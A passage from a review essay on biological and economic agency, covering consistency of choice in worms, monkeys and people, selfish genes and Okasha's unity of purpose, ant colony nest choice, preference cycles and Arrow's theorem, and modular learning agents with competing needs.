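
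### Whether simple animals are more consistent than people

The budget tests differ too much for their scores to show which species is most consistent. The worms' average choices contained no contradictions, the monkeys scored between 0.83 and 1, and the Dutch adults averaged 0.88. Ross's suggestion that insects are better examples of economic agents than people might lead us to expect something like this order. But averaging hides individual worms' errors, while each Dutch adult was tested individually across 25 budgets. The monkeys also had months of practice with drinks they could taste immediately, while the people faced unfamiliar gambles for money and learned only at the end what they had won.

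Differences between groups of people are also large. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on 50 budgets, a harder test than the Dutch sample took. If the gap between the two samples reflects education, age or the laboratory setting, a comparison between species would also have to control for such factors, though education has no obvious equivalent in worms.

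A few experiments have given people and monkeys nearly the same task. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, people chose between pairs of milkshakes that a machine delivered into their mouths, a design Pastor-Bernier and colleagues had used with monkeys and juices. According to the paper, monkeys can complete far more trials than people, which allows more thorough tests of the same individual. The evidence on monkeys therefore tends to be more detailed, even when the tasks match.

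*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared how the two species violate a more demanding rule, the independence axiom, and found their choices comparable. The axiom requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still does after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. In *Risky choice*, three monkeys seldom reversed their preferences outright, but the strength of those preferences shifted about as often and as much as has been reported for people. The paper suggests that the monkeys' long experience with the gambles may explain why outright reversals were so rare. When the tasks are similar, monkeys seem about as consistent as people.

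Armin Schulz argues in *Phylogenetic Economics* (2024) that even well-matched comparisons between species need careful interpretation. Two species may choose alike because they face similar problems or because they inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare many species, examine how their ways of choosing vary with their environments, and correct for how closely the species are related. Schulz thinks such work could show which situations favour which kinds of decision-making, but he thinks it can't confirm or refute an economic theory of human choice.

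The existing experiments are better evidence about which kinds of choice are consistent than about which species are. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, mice had fully transitive preferences among rewards that differed only in volume or only in probability. The budget tests on worms, monkeys and people each involved two goods of the same kind (two bacteria, two drinks or two accounts). Many of the violations occurred when the choice involved trading one kind of consideration against another, such as nectar against the depth of a flower, raisins against distance from safety, or food against harmful light. The hummingbirds' choices between volume and sweetness and the worms' choices among odours are exceptions. Still, a high score on a test with two juices is weak evidence of an ordering that also covers danger, and so are the rats' orderly choices between sugar and brain stimulation.

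## Whether the parts of an organism or colony share a purpose

The male fruit flies whose rankings of females were consistent had more offspring as a result. In a related species, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males mate normally but carry a variant of the X chromosome that kills every sperm with a Y chromosome, so they make far fewer viable sperm than other males. Part of these males' genome works against the rest, and no test of their choices would reveal this.

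In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its parts work towards the same overall goal.

### Okasha's condition

Biologists often explain behaviour as if the animal had thought it through. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes this "want" to stand for the evolutionary function of the behaviour, not a literal desire. But he thinks that describing wants adds something to describing functions, because functions belong to separate traits while wants belong to the whole animal. A biologist can state the function of each trait even if the traits work against each other, but has to assume that the functions fit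 together to say what the animal is trying to do.

A person has unity of purpose when their goals are mostly consistent and their actions tend to further those goals. Okasha finds biological parallels for failures of each condition. An ant infected by a liver fluke still forages, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle. The ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, but the killing would work against the mother's goal of leaving surviving offspring.

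In a review that shares the book's title, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that the condition is either too strict or too vague. If one trait that evolved for another reason destroys unity of purpose, few organisms have it. If some disunity is acceptable, we need to know how much. Some flowering plants, for example, carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, which benefits those genes because plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. Okasha says that sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson answers that we could just as well say the plant tolerates it, since people also tolerate much conflict among their own motives. This is a good objection to using unity of purpose as a yes-or-no test. Okasha's 2022 paper requires only "nearly enough" unity, so it is important to find out how much conflict organisms contain.

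### Conflicting interests and conflicting values

Parts of an organism have a conflict of interest if they gain from different outcomes. If they gain from the same outcomes but score the options differently, they differ only in valuation.

A mouse's hunger and fear circuits value actions differently, but they share an evolutionary interest. Their cells carry essentially the same genes, which reach the next generation only if the mouse or its relatives reproduce. A meal that gets the mouse killed therefore does nothing to spread the genes in its hunger circuit. The planner and the habit controller in an over-trained rat also share an interest, although they assign different values to pressing the lever. A male fly's X and Y chromosomes do not share an interest, because a sperm that carries one leaves out the other.

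Conflicts of interest between the parts threaten agency in Okasha's sense more deeply than differences in valuation do. If the parts gain from different outcomes, there may be no outcome that counts as success for the whole, and better information would not remove the conflict. If the parts differ only in valuation, the organism still has a goal, though it may pursue it badly. But such differences can damage straightforward agency just as much. All the parts of Williams and Williams's pigeons stood to gain from food, yet the birds kept pecking even though pecking prevented the food from arriving. An organism can thus have unity of purpose without a single valuing process or even one stable ordering.

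### Grafen's maximising organism

The biologist Alan Grafen tried to make the comparison between organisms and agents mathematical. He described an organism's phenotype, its body and behaviour, as an "instrument" that it uses "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity it is trying to maximise. He looked for proofs that population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies change, corresponds to optimisation theory, which describes which option an agent should choose. Roughly, if every organism already does as well as its options allow, selection has no variant to favour, and if some do better than others, selection favours the genes of those that do better.

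The analogy assumes that a gene can spread only by helping the organisms that carry it, or their relatives, to reproduce. The fly's X chromosome is an exception. The analogy also fits poorly when organisms cannot reliably pass on the best phenotype. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and S, and fitness is 0.9 with two copies of A, 1 with one of each, and 0.2 with two copies of S. (The sickle-cell gene works somewhat like this where malaria is common.) Having one of each is best, but when two such parents mate, half of their offspring on average get two copies of the same version. Selection stops changing the frequencies when S makes up one-ninth of the copies. At that point, 79% of newborns have two copies of A and a fitness of 0.9.

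According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Biologists who assume this must support it with evidence about the traits they study.

### Genes that cheat

In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) define these elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of the organism's other genes, even if the organism's fitness falls. Driving genes do this by getting into more than the usual half of the offspring.

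Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, calculate when a driving gene can spread. Suppose it reaches a fraction (1 + t)/2 of a carrier's offspring, where t is between 0 and 1, and reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction c. An ordinary gene reaches half of a full-sized family, so a rare driving gene spreads if:

(1 − c)(1 + t)/2 > 1/2, or equivalently c < t(1 − c)

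If t = 0.8, the gene reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring. If c = 0.3, a carrier has 70 offspring for every 100 it would otherwise have had. The gene then reaches 63 of them, compared with 50 for an ordinary gene in a family of 100, so it spreads even though it reduces the number of offspring each carrier has.

Imprinted genes, whose effects depend on which parent they came from, create another kind of conflict. David Haig explained many of them by the demands offspring make on their mothers. Suppose extra nourishment raises a fetus's chance of survival by 0.1 but lowers that of the mother's next offspring, which will have a different father, by 0.3. A gene the fetus inherited from its mother has a half chance of being in the next offspring, so it gains 0.1 and loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A gene from the father gains 0.1 and loses nothing. Selection therefore favours paternal copies that increase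 the fetus's demands and maternal copies that restrain them. If both offspring had the same father, the two copies would have the same chance of being in the next one, and the conflict would disappear.

Robert Trivers went further and suggested that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha calls this hypothesis interesting but speculative and doesn't rely on it. Conflict among genes need not produce conflicting motives. The sperm-killing X chromosome, for instance, acts in the testes, independently of the male's brain.

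### The parliament of genes

Genes can profit at the organism's expense, yet many organisms behave as though they were maximising fitness. Egbert Leigh suggested an explanation in 1971. A gene that distorts a trait for its own benefit harms most of the other genes in the organism. These genes far outnumber the distorter, and a mutation in any of them that suppresses it can spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority, or "commonwealth", usually defeats a small "cabal".

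Scott and West tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations, and found that a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. For example, a suppressor that reduces a carrier's offspring by 5% will spread against a gene that reduces them by 30%. It won't spread against a gene that reduces them by only 3%, but that gene does little harm. Selection also tends to make weak distorters stronger, because stronger ones get into more offspring, and suppressors can then spread against them. When Scott and West let distorters and suppressors arise all over the genome, the majority of genes generally prevailed over the distorters, whatever the genome's size or mutation rate. Models of a driving X chromosome, an imprinted gene for helping others and a gene carried between bacteria showed the same pattern.

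These results concern only genes that benefit from changing a trait of the organism. Scott and West set aside drivers like Segregation Distorter in *Drosophila melanogaster*, which disrupts the development of rival sperm. Such genes gain nothing from distorting the organism's other traits, but they can still harm the organism. Suppression can also take a very long time. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some driving genes may have persisted in natural populations for hundreds of thousands of years.

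Okasha adds that organisms have general defences against internal conflict. Meiosis normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg, inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits competition among them, and programmed cell death removes some cells that might otherwise multiply at the body's expense. The theory and the success of models based on fitness give good reason to think that most organisms have approximate unity of purpose.

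### Ants and colonies

Researchers can test the parts of an ant colony separately from the whole, because each ant can also choose alone. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, offered *Temnothorax* ants a difficult choice between two nest sites, sometimes with an unattractive decoy. Isolated ants changed their preference between the two sites depending on their experience of the decoy. Whole colonies kept the same preferences whether or not the decoy was there.

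Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies split roughly equally between nests A and B. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but had an even brighter interior, to see whether B would become more popular. The decoys had no effect. With only 26 colonies, a rise from 13 choices of B to 16 would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the experiment rules out only a fairly large effect. Sasaki and Pratt's comparison is stronger evidence because their decoy changed what lone ants preferred.

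When an ant colony moves, scouts search for nest sites. A scout that accepts a site leads another ant there, and that ant inspects the site for itself. Once a quorum of ants is at the site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* shows that the colony can choose well if each ant accepts a site that is good enough and otherwise keeps searching.

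In a simplified example, ants differ in how demanding they are, so 60% of visitors accept nest A, 50% accept nest B and 30% accept a decoy. Ten ants visit each nest, and each ant that accepts a nest brings two new visitors.

| Round | Visitors to A | Visitors to B | Visitors to the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 10 | 1.3 |

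With a quorum of 20, the colony moves to A in the fifth round, although no ant has compared A with B. The decoy may draw away some scouts, but it doesn't change how any ant judges the other two nests. If every ant instead visited all three nests and the decoy biased them all in the same direction, averaging their opinions would not remove the bias.

Real ants do vary in this way. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that workers of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, differed in their response thresholds and that their colonies preferred the better of two options. They suggest that brains could use the same method, since a neuron either fires or doesn't.

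*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) reports that colonies outperformed lone ants on a difficult perceptual task but did worse on an easy one. Lone ants also took longer to move when two nests were similar than when they were different, while colonies took less time. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) used decision times to test whether options compete directly, which should make choosing between two slower than accepting one. Lone ants' decision times matched this prediction, whereas colonies seemed to evaluate the options in parallel.

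### Whether the ant or the colony is the agent

Ross doesn't require an agent to be an organism, so for him the colony is a better candidate than a lone ant, because the colony kept its ordering of nests when the decoy appeared and the lone ants didn't. But the colony doesn't obviously have one valuing process, because no ant needs to rank the nests. A defender of a common currency could point to the number of ants at each nest, which tends to rise with the nest's quality and determines where the colony moves. But that number shows how the competition between nests is going, and the ants don't start with it. Hayden and Niv raised a similar doubt about apparent value signals in the brain.

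Choosing a nest is also an unusually easy case for Okasha's condition. All the ants will live in whichever nest the colony picks, so they have much the same interest in picking a good one. The experiments show that a colony can overcome differences in how its members value nests, but they do not test conflicts of interest, which colonies also have. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, and Wilson describes fire ant workers that carry a particular version of one gene and kill queens that lack it. A colony might act as one agent when it chooses a nest and as several rivals when it rears queens. Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they closely resemble a single organism.

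The lone ants' inconsistency may also make them look less like agents than they are. A *Temnothorax* ant normally chooses a nest as part of a colony, and it might be more consistent in choices it usually makes alone. So we can conclude from the experiments only that the colony is the better candidate for an agent when ants choose nests.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a more general test. Something is a candidate for having goals if it could be moved to a random place in its normal environment and still maintain itself and reproduce, without being fitted back into a particular position. Most organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, which is why beekeepers can move whole hives. Organs usually fail, and so do human genes generally, because a gene moved to a random place in the nucleus would not be copied.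 But retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome, pass if they carry the instructions for their own copying machinery. A candidate therefore doesn't necessarily share the interests of the organism around it. A worker ant does less well on the test than its colony, since it can survive for a while but usually reproduces its genes through the colony. Bourrat and Barron do not claim that every candidate has goals.

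### Whether biological agency explains anything

Some biologists and philosophers think the search for agents does more harm than good. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) defines the term as modelling something as "making a choice in order to achieve a goal", and warns that people find such thinking hard to resist. In Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's experiment, people attributed intentions even to a circle and two triangles moving around a screen.

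Dennett had asked critics for cases in which this way of thinking misled biologists, and Veit offers some from microbiology. Some *Pseudomonas* bacteria produce a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where they get more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue benefit from the mat and eventually destroy it. Biologists called them cheats, which suggested that a successful group would have to get rid of them. But the mutants can also leave the mat and start new ones. In an experiment by Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues, groups whose life cycle included the cheats had higher fitness than groups from which the experimenters removed them. In *Myxococcus* bacteria, a cheat that couldn't form viable spores on its own evolved into a type that could, and that dominated its competitors.

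These cases show that the word "cheat" can hide a useful hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against all talk of agents, because biologists could have used the same language to describe the mutants as founders of new groups. Veit acknowledges that it is hard to tell in advance when such language will help. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends the concept as a kind of model. Every model simplifies, so treating an ant as an agent can be useful even if the ant has no beliefs. Veit reports Okasha's reply that biologists' frequent use of the idea doesn't prove it useful if they find it hard to stop using it.

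The current dispute is over the bolder claim that agency is a real property of all living things. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, write that "there is no life without agency". James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject this in *Biological agency* (2025). They argue that an organism's apparent goals are either adaptations, which natural selection explains, or mental representations, which only some animals have, so "biological agency" has nothing left to explain. They also criticise the idea that a system's goal is whatever state it reliably reaches from different starting points and returns to after a disturbance. They object that multicellular organisms reliably reach death, which nobody thinks is their goal.

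Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that anyone who says natural selection and ordinary mechanisms cannot explain agency would need strong proof, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, want to judge talk of goals by whether researchers can test it and use it to discover new capabilities. Bourrat and Barron take a middle position, arguing that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses, but may leave out critical details.

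DiFrisco and Gawne's objection is strongest when biologists infer a goal from an outcome and then use the goal to explain that outcome. The claim that a colony has a stable ranking of nests is different because it makes a testable prediction about what the colony will do when a decoy appears. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept that prediction and still deny that the word "agency" adds anything to it. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) suggests measuring agency by how well a system resolves the "frustrations" between its parts, including by accepting a short-term loss to reach a better state later. This measure applies more directly to conflicting parts, and it allows a whole to have more agency than its parts combined. An organism could also have more or less agency even if no single process values all its options.

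## What happens when several rankings decide together

An animal can choose inconsistently even if each of its valuation processes is consistent. For example, a mouse's hunger, thirst and fear might each rank three feeding sites, with fear ranking the safest site first.

| Process | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | A | B | C |
| Thirst | B | C | A |
| Fear | C | A | B |

Each process is a subagent, a part of the mouse with its own complete ordering. If the mouse follows the majority, it prefers A to B (hunger and fear agree), B to C (hunger and thirst agree) and C to A (thirst and fear agree). No utility function can represent these circular preferences, even though each process has a utility function of its own. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in the eighteenth century.

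The mouse can still act, but where it goes depends on the order in which it compares the sites, because the site it considers last always wins. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up at C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up at A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up at B.

### Choosing a partner by majority

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether people choose this way. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the partners ranked X, Y, Z on intelligence; Y, Z, X on looks; and Z, X, Y on wealth. The students compared two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. May explained that these students took whichever partner was better on two of the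 three criteria.

All 17 cycles went in the direction the majority explanation predicts, which supports that explanation. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, one of which is this cycle and another its reverse, so if all 62 students had chosen at random, we would expect about eight cycles in each direction. Carelessness, or being forced to choose between equally attractive partners, should also produce some cycles both ways.

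The other 45 students chose consistently, although May had designed the partners so that the criteria conflicted as much as possible. His broader conclusion, that utility theory cannot even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations, therefore goes well beyond the experiment. Cycles were also rare in *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021), which had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and long-term relationships. Models that assume transitive preferences explained their choices better than models that allow intransitive ones. The two experiments are compatible if cycles arise mainly when the criteria conflict in a particular pattern.

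Errors can also look like cyclic preferences. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every possible pair from a list of 13. Only three students avoided cycles. But when he repeated the test two months later, fewer than 10% of the original cycles recurred.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used the time people take to choose to separate errors from preferences in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. People usually decide more slowly when they value two options almost equally, and they also make most of their errors in these choices, so a cycle caused by error should usually contain at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. Participants' usual choices formed about 20 of 95 possible cycles in the first experiment and 47 of 306 in the second. Every choice was faster than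 the participant's typical one in 54% of these cycles in the first experiment and 90% in the second. A stricter analysis also found cycles that, they argue, no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain.

These cycles need not come from majority choice. In the most common ones, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a lot more money. This is closer to how the grey jays treated raisins than to how May's students counted criteria.

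Some lotteries produce something like a vote. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. If we draw once from A and once from B, A pays more in five of the nine equally likely combinations. B beats C equally often, and so does C against A. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences, although all three lotteries pay 5 on average. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) tested lotteries designed on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Michael Birnbaum has replied that shifting transitive preferences combined with errors could explain these results, and the dispute is not settled.

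### Arrow's theorem inside one head

A different way of combining the rankings might seem to solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining a finite number of rankings runs into trouble if there are at least two rankings and three options. He considered these requirements:

- Order: the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever the separate rankings are.
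- Unanimity: if every ranking puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the separate rankings order X and Y.
- No dictator: no single ranking always prevails whenever it puts one option above another.

No rule can meet all five. Arrow was thinking of citizens, but his proof applies equally to rankings inside one person, as Walasek and Brown also point out. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause explored this connection in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. They treated a person's different points of view as the voters in Arrow's proof, and argued that economists should not assume such a person has one overall ordering.

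Whether Arrow's theorem is a problem for organisms depends on whether they have to meet the same requirements as a fair constitution. A dictator is objectionable in a state because other citizens' wishes ought to count, but there is no injustice in a mouse's fear always overriding its hunger. A dictatorial ranking would also give the mouse a stable ordering and a single valuing process, so an organism with several internal rankings could still be a straightforward agent if one of them ruled. The rule "safety first, then food" is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, because the safety ranking prevails whenever two sites differ in safety. The objection to this rule is practical, since a mouse that always put safety first might starve.

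The requirement of unrestricted domain may be too strong. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that it makes little sense when the "voters" are a person's reasons. A citizen can change her vote while the candidates stay the same, but how kind an act is depends on what the act is like, so a ranking of acts by kindness can't change unless the acts do. This is a good reply for fixed reasons, but it is less convincing for needs, because a mouse's hunger can lead to a different ranking of the same two sites an hour later. Even with fixed rankings, there are versions of Arrow's theorem that apply if the options are varied enough and the rule treats two pairs of options alike whenever the rankings of them follow the same pattern. The mouse's majority cycle also requires only a single set of rankings.

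Some restrictions on the rankings do prevent cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority choice among an odd number of voters is transitive if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. For example, a mouse might be deciding how far to go from its burrow. If fear favours 0 metres, thirst 2 and hunger 5, then 2 metres beats every other distance by at least two processes to one. No ordering of the three feeding sites fits this pattern, because whichever site is in the middle is some process's last choice.

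Even unanimity can be questioned, although going elsewhere seems to serve no purpose when hunger, thirst and fear all favour the same site. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that conflicts within a person can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose someone has a free evening and wants both to write and to exercise. Treat each motive as a player that can hold out for the whole evening or accept half. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each motive does.

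| | Exercise gives way | Exercise holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gives way | Writing 3, exercise 3 | Writing 1, exercise 4 |
| Writing holds out | Writing 4, exercise 1 | Writing 2, exercise 2 |

The motive to write does better by holding out whatever the motive to exercise does, and vice versa. If both hold out, the person dithers and each motive gets 2, although sharing the evening would have given each 3. This result fails the unanimity requirement because both motives rank sharing above dithering. Comparing motives to players in a game works best for parts that can respond to each other, as a person's long-term projects perhaps can. It isn't obvious that a mouse's thirst circuit could hold out or give way.

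A brain can often violate the independence requirement without much harm. Suppose five processes each rank A, B and C, and the brain combines their rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three processes rank them A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the overall ranking is B-A-C. If the two processes switch to B-A-C, A gets 8 points and B still gets 7. A has overtaken B although no process has changed its ranking of those two options. This is odd, but the animal has one complete and transitive ordering both before and after the change.

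The harm arises if the animal awards points only to the options in front of it. Under the original rankings, A beats B by three points to two when C is absent, but B beats A by seven to six when C appears. This is a decoy effect, like the one in the hummingbird example, and no single stable ordering could produce it. An animal could avoid it by scoring every option it might meet on one permanent list, but that would take a good memory and a lot of calculation.

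### Adding up strengths

Arrow's rule uses only the order in which each process ranks the options, so a slight preference for A over B counts the same as a strong one. If the strengths of preferences can be compared across processes, one simple way to avoid the problem is to add them up. Suppose the mouse's three processes give the sites these scores.

| Process | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
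| Hunger | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Fear | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The same rankings produced the cycle, but the totals give a single order, A-B-C. The totals are a utility function for the whole mouse.

But thirst's scores could just as well be 0, 10 and 8. Thirst would rank the sites in the same order, and B's lead over C would still be one-fifth of its lead over A. The totals, however, would be 12 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, so the mouse would prefer B to C and C to A. To decide which totals are right, we need to know how much a point of thirst counts compared with a point of hunger. That would put both on a common scale, so a weighted sum can't explain how an animal manages without one.

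Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, presents a theorem of John Harsanyi's about options that can include gambles. If the parts and the whole all value gambles by their expected utility, and the whole agrees with the parts whenever they are unanimous, the whole's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. We can't use the theorem to explain why the whole has a coherent ordering, because it assumes that the whole already has one. Danan also notes that the weights are almost arbitrary until we fix the scale for measuring each part's utility. He proves that if the parts leave some options unranked, no rule can preserve all the requirements, and we have to give up either completeness or part of expected utility theory for the whole.

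An organism also needs a way to register the strengths it adds up. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides limited resources among competing brain systems. Each system has private information about how much it needs. If a system can gain resources by overstating its need, the coordinator can't simply add up the strengths it receives. This problem should matter less for hunger and fear, because their circuits share an evolutionary interest.

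Even a system that adds correctly can be inconsistent if its weights change. Suppose site C is next to a noisy stream, and the sound of water doubles the weight of thirst whenever C is on offer. With only A and B on offer, A wins by 12 to 11. With B and C, B wins by 16 to 14. With A and C, C wins by 14 to 12. The mouse's choices again form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three sites are on offer, B wins, so adding C also reverses the mouse's choice between A and B. Unlike dehydration, the sound of the stream changes the weight of thirst without changing the need for water.

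The weights may depend on time as well as on cues. Valdés-Edwards and Valdés-Prieto (2015), in *Neuronal Utility and Choice by an Organism*, model choice as a race between brain processes, each of which evaluates possible actions. The organism performs the action whose evaluation finishes first. The time a process takes is roughly:

starting time + 1 / speed

The starting time depends on how many cells the information has to pass through. The speed rises with how desirable the action is to that process, how intense the relevant stimulus is, and how much weight the process has gained through experience or education.

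Suppose an emotional process and a slower, more careful one race to decide an action, and each takes its starting time plus 1 divided by its speed. In arbitrary units, the emotional process has a starting time of 1 and a speed of 0.25, and the careful one has a starting time of 3 and a speed of 1. The emotional process takes 1 + 4 = 5 and the careful one takes 3 + 1 = 4, so the careful one wins. If every outcome becomes ten times as desirable, both speeds rise tenfold. The emotional process then takes 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the careful one takes 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, so the emotional one wins. A chooser that compared desirabilities on one scale would make the same choice both times, because multiplying every value by ten leaves their order the same. Valdés-Edwards and Valdés-Prieto show that the race gives the same choices as a single optimiser under restrictive conditions. Outside those conditions,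 an organism could assign a desirability to every action and still lack a stable ordering.

### Why a brain might have conflicting parts

Natural selection might not replace competing processes with a single one, even if they cause so much trouble. In a mathematical study, *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole has only one purpose.

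An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a mouse's best policy is to approach food only when the amount of food, on a scale from 0 to 3, is greater than the danger on the same scale. Its hunger circuit receives information only about food and pushes the mouse forwards in proportion to the amount. Its fear circuit receives information only about danger and pushes the mouse backwards in the same way. The mouse follows the stronger push, so it always makes the right decision. But when danger is 3 and food is 2, the hunger circuit still pushes the mouse towards food, even though the mouse should stay away. For each circuit to always push for the right decision, it would need information about both food and danger, which would require extra wiring. If the brain can't support that wiring, the conflicting circuits are the best design available.

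Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can arise inside a collective even when selection acts only on the collective. So a person or animal can feel pulled in two directions without containing parts that have different evolutionary interests. The result describes what an optimal brain can be like, but does not establish how much of the conflict in real brains arises this way.

Separate subagents may also learn better. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that had to keep four internal levels, such as water and energy, close to a target. The agents moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. They could perceive only the nine nearest squares and their own internal levels, which fell slightly at every step. An agent that stayed with one resource would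 therefore run short of the other three.

One kind of agent was a single neural network that learned from one combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, which together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single network. Each of the four learned from its own reward and gave a value to each possible move. The agent added up the four values for each move and made the move with the highest total.

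Learning programs usually have to make random moves at first to discover their surroundings. The single learner did better when it had a longer period of random exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The modular learner did as well as or better than the best single learner with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each module learns from the exploration that the others cause. When the agent goes to get water, for example, its food module learns about places that the food module would not have led it to.

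Halfway through another experiment, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, although its target was 5 and neither agent had encountered such a high value. The single learner's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner's remained stable. The same group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular learners also coped well with changing environments and a growing number of needs. It suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

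The simulations are better evidence for separate learning than for choice without a common scale. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the later paper's subagents as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 simulations, this competition consisted of adding up the modules' values. The needs had the same target and reward formula, so the programmers had already set how much a unit of one need was worth relative to a unit of another. The modular agent combined its needs only when it selected an action, but it still combined them on one scale.

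The comparison in the 2022 paper also changed more than the number of learners. Both agents received rewards for reducing a quantity called drive, but the paper defined drive differently for each. For the single learner, drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the shortfalls. For each module, it was the square of its own shortfall. Suppose one need is 3 below its target, another is 1 below, and the rest are satisfied. The single learner's drive is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06, and satisfying the smaller need reduces it by only 0.06. The modules' drives add up to 9 + 1 = 10, and satisfying the smaller need reduces this by 1. The single learner therefore gained much less reward for satisfying small needs while a large one remained. Some of the modular agent's advantage could come from this difference in rewards.

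### Whether multiple selves can explain anything

If we can add as many subagents as we like, we can explain any behaviour. In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler made this worry precise. They supposed that a chooser has several orderings of the options and that each choice only has to be the best available according to one of them. They proved that they could explain any pattern of choices with one fewer ordering than there are options.

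The proof is short. Suppose there are ten options, and let W be one that the chooser does not take when all ten are available. For each of the other nine, write an ordering that puts that option first and W second.

- If the chooser takes one of the nine from some menu, the ordering that puts it first explains the choice.
- If the chooser takes W, at least one of the nine must be missing from the menu, because the chooser does not take W from the full menu. The ordering that puts the missing option first has W second, so W is the best option available according to that ordering.

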